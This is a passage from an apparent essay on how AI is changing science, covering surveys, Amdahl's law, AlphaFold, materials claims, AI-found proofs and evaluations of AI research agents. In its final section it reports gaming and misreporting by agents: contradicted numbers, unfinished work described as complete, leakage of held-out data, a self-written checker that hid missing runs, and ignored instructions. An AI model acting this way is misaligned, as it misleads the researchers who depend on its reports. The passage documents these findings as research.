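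AI companies have produced much of the other recent evidence. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey. Google and Google DeepMind carried out the project with MIT FutureTech, and 15 of the 18 authors list an affiliation with one of the two companies.

The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and UK, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which Gamble (2026) rounds up to "nearly half" in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved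 time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

These are people's own estimates, and the researchers came from online panels that may over-represent frequent AI users. A growing backlog may mean that laboratories are falling behind, or only that hypotheses have become easier to generate, in which case a laboratory could be testing as many as before and choosing from a better list. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, which is more worrying because Hao and colleagues found the same thing with a completely different method.

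In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji found even more optimism, with 98% of survey respondents expecting AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study's 1,819 scientists had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, and the expectations of a product's users are weak evidence about discovery. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages, and faster writing is what the production-progress paradox would predict.

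### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

The survey results fit a simple formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s to show the limits of parallel computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of a research project 100 times faster, the whole project becomes about 1.98 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.005)). Even if that half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

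| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share becomes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

In biology, much of the remaining work is physical. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that laboratory automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on talks with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck.

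AI's effect on research output could differ widely between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with the company's own models, includes scenarios for how far AI could raise output. In statistics and computer science, current abilities would roughly double it, and automating every non-physical step would raise it 15- or 16-fold. The gains would be smaller in biology and chemistry because of laboratory work. Anthropic's economists say these figures depend on their assumptions and are not forecasts.

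Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up science, but it gives no reason to expect AI to slow science down. That would happen only if AI made the remaining work slower. In the example above, the untouched half would have to take about twice as long to cancel the gain. Swamping reviewers with papers or sending laboratories after false leads could slow that work, but none of these studies measures an effect nearly that large.

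The formula also assumes a fixed list of steps, which AI may change. If a model can predict which ten of 1,000 compounds will work, a laboratory can skip most of its experiments, even if each one takes as long as before.

### Forecasts of much faster progress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, this tenfold acceleration is possible only if the work AI cannot speed up takes no more than a tenth of the time research takes now.

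Amodei knows that experiments and clinical trials take time. But he has in mind a system more capable than Nobel laureates across most fields, which would design better experiments and invent new measurement methods as well as analyse data. He argues that a few such inventions drove much of the past progress in biology. His company would profit if investors and customers believed the forecast, which is a reason for caution but doesn't refute it.

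Narayanan and Kapoor presented their essay as a counterpoint to predictions of this kind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, objected that the essay was about AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the AI leaders were talking about very different future systems. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to develop into human-level general AI, so he was not defending existing products. He considered the essay's topic worthwhile but its framing misleading.

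The objection is largely right about the essay's framing, and the AI proofs of 2026 have already made July 2025 an outdated baseline. But the objection applies to some mechanisms more than others. Future systems might write reliable code, find simple laws behind their own predictions and bring overlooked papers to scientists' attention. They would not by themselves change how universities hire or how quickly a drug's side effects appear. Better answers from AI could even make Thurston's problem worse, because people would have less reason to work things out for themselves.

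By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis from whether AI adoption would slow science to how institutions could benefit from AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

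Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where many people predict that superintelligent AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptics are right about the bottleneck but stop too soon, because finding it is "only the *starting point* of analysis". They would also ask whether drug testing can become faster, what the obstacles are to testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

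## AlphaFold, new materials, mathematical proofs and automated research

Statistics on science as a whole average over very different uses of AI, so it helps to look at four well-known cases separately. For each, the questions are whether leakage could explain the apparent success and whether the result advanced the field or only added to its output.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

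AlphaFold's main test was CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined or will soon determine, but have not yet made public. Entrants receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental structures. CASP is a common task framework, meaning that outsiders set the task and score entries on unseen data. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such contests because the test answers cannot leak into the entrants' training data.

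At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 predicted the protein backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method (Jumper and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Although the answers were secret, a test protein could still closely resemble one in the training data. But AlphaFold 2 also did well in the hardest category, proteins with no similar known structure to copy. Its median score there was 87 out of 100, against 92 overall, so resemblance explains little of its success.

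The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, examined AlphaFold 2's effect on later research. According to Google DeepMind's summary of the study, scientists who used the system submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and these were more likely to differ from known ones. Early users may have been unusually productive anyway, so it is uncertain how much of the increase is due to AlphaFold 2. The finding about unfamiliar structures runs against the narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues found for AI-assisted papers in general. In this field, predictions seem to have encouraged experiments rather than replaced them. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about understanding still applies, since AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it.

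AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. The accuracy of these predictions depends much more on resemblance to the training data. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on a benchmark they built, Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules, all made public after the cutoff date for the models' training data. The models did well on complexes that resembled their training data, but their accuracy fell steeply as the resemblance decreased.

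A cutoff date prevents temporal leakage, but a structure published last month may be nearly identical to one published ten years ago. A high average score may therefore be a fair estimate for a chemist modifying a known drug, but it is too optimistic for one working on an unfamiliar target.

### New materials

In late 2023, *Nature* published two papers on AI and new materials. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and considered about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

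Kapoor and Narayanan cite rebuttals of both papers. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of DeepMind's structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the structures, for instance, contained scarce radioactive elements, so they are unlikely to have practical uses.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder, which the automated analysis had misidentified as the new, ordered compounds.

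DeepMind stood by its claims. Merchant and colleagues had noted that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that some predictions are sound, but it covers only about 0.2% of the 380,000. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

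That concession considerably weakens the claim of novelty, which rested on the software's analysis. The A-Lab did show that a robot can carry out syntheses with little human help. The 2.2 million structures are best treated as a list of candidates, which may be valuable if chemists can pick out the useful ones. Leakage in the usual sense was not the main problem in either case. REFORMS may matter more here than Kapoor and colleagues expected, because the A-Lab's verification was automated and unreliable.

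### Mathematical proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies essentially the smallest possible error bound for the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a small program, the kernel, check every step.

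Leakage inflates test scores, which are estimates from a sample. It cannot make such a proof wrong, because a proof does not depend on a sample. If Claude had found the entire argument in its training data, the theorem would still be true, but Claude would deserve less credit.

A machine-checked proof can also fail if the formal statement differs from the original problem, the code relies on an unproved assumption, or the checker has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses these possibilities. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept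 a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

None of this tells mathematicians why the Riemann hypothesis is true, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor used Thurston's story about foliations to illustrate. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version of the proof ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

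Work on understanding the proof began at once. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a shorter version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude within five days. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and it passed six checkers. But a shorter program doesn't necessarily explain the proof, and some of the cut material may have been padding.

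Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also omits the proof of a key arithmetic bound. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains why these accounts are incomplete. The argument has one hard estimate, about sums over prime numbers, and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. Human readers can already follow those two steps, but the accounts do not yet fully explain the estimate.

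The ideas have also started to spread. Alpöge's announcement suggested a new proof of a theorem of Pierre Deligne about an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. An AI-generated account of the proof appeared online, and Zhang rewrote the argument in *On an elementary proof of Weil II* (2026) because that account was not well polished. Other mathematicians can use the theorem without following its proof. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper in a neighbouring area, already cites the announcement.

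So far, mathematicians have not abandoned the subject as they abandoned foliations. Hundreds of them crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. But two weeks of excitement about the most famous problem in mathematics is weak evidence of what will happen to less famous results. Thurston blamed the way mathematicians give credit, and Terence Tao has argued for changing it. In a lecture McBurnett quotes, Tao called for more emphasis on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding each one "its right proof rather than its first proof".

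A second AI result, from October 2026, is further along. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and they used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

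*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a million numbers, this would save only about 1% of the steps (1,000,000^0.0008 is roughly 1.01), even if the new steps were no slower than the old ones.

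The theoretical importance is much greater. Researchers had shown that many problems can be converted into one another, and used these conversions as evidence that the problems were hard. The same conversions now provide faster algorithms for problems such as comparing the structures of RNA molecules. Claude's key step computes only a few chosen entries in the product of two large tables of numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

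They simplified and extended Claude's algorithm, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. Other researchers soon used swarms of AI agents to help cut the explanation of the key step from about 18 pages to seven. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain.

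Their idea relies on pairs of numbers that have no 1 in the same binary position. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010, so adding them combines their 1s to give 111, or 7. Searching for sums of such pairs becomes a problem about combining sets of positions, for which simple methods exist. Most pairs overlap, so the algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random until any pair it needs is likely to have been free of overlap at least once.

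Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open whether a similar speed-up was possible when more than three numbers must add up to zero. Chan and colleagues' simpler approach gives one for every odd count of numbers, a result they call an "unintended byproduct". An AI-generated, Lean-checked solution posted online appears to use the same basic method for 3SUM, but Chan and colleagues found no human-written explanation of it.

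The 3SUM case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that understanding matters, because a clearer argument led to a theorem that the original method seemed unable to reach. It also counts against their fear that AI answers will drive people away, since within weeks people had worked out what Claude had found, partly by using AI. Length probably explains much of the difference from the Riemann proof, as specialists can read 18 pages in a day.

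### AI agents as researchers

In mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel can accept or reject a proof, but most research has no equivalent check. To test agents on such research, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). An agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answers online or in its training data.

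The team, which includes Narayanan, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new cases. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power. It ran on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program.

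The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including literature searches and hundreds of hours of computing. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few detection methods, found that they failed, and argued that no method of the required kind could work.

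The agents asked AI reviewers for comments and received many of the same objections that the human reviewers later made, but they mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent and ignored instructions on page limits and exploration time.

Two papers are too few for a general conclusion. The reviewers, who had also co-written the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. One member of the study's core team had co-written one of the original papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others could judge, but the detailed logs and agent-written paper for one project remained private. They did not give human researchers the same six days, so although the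 study shows that the agents fell short of a strong conference paper, it does not show how people would have done under the same limits.

The choice of model is less of a worry because the team repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. That agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a realistic dataset, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and again contributed nothing substantially new. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative in their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and expect faster progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

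A larger test followed in October 2026. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The scientists also specified what a good follow-up must contain. Nine AI models attempted each one, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition.

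More seriously, 114 submissions failed an integrity check. In 90 of them, the paper did not match its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work as complete when the agent had not completed it. The agents also used held-out data during development in 23 submissions, which is a form of leakage.

| Model | Integrity conditions met | Task conditions met | Papers that passed the integrity check |
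| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 of 15 |

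The table includes Opus 4.8, the main model in the shadow evaluations, so it is the closest substitute for rerunning those evaluations with newer models. Opus 5.5 met far more of the conditions than Opus 4.8, and GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. A result from Opus 4.8 therefore probably understates what the best agents could do by late 2026.

The finding of zero valid papers also depends on strict grading, since a submission failed if it missed a single condition. Nearly all the submissions lacked some required file or record, such as a plan written before the evaluation. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra passed on four of the 15 problems. But GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, so its lead over the other models deserves some caution.

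An agent's own checks can be worthless. In one case, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete and did not detect the missing four. Lee and colleagues found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 runs they examined closely.

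Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt by Opus 4.8 to hide or misrepresent results. Different definitions may partly explain this, because a mismatch between paper and code fails Lee and colleagues' check even if it was careless rather than deceptive. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five false or invented results that way.

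OpenAI has described a more successful case. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the company said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model (refine it after its initial training) and had saved researchers several weeks. But they point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 does not mention this contribution.

Even if the claim is accurate, it is consistent with the papers being rejected. Post-training often has a measurable target, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that raise the score. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly at deciding which ideas and experiments were worth pursuing, where they had no such score to guide them.
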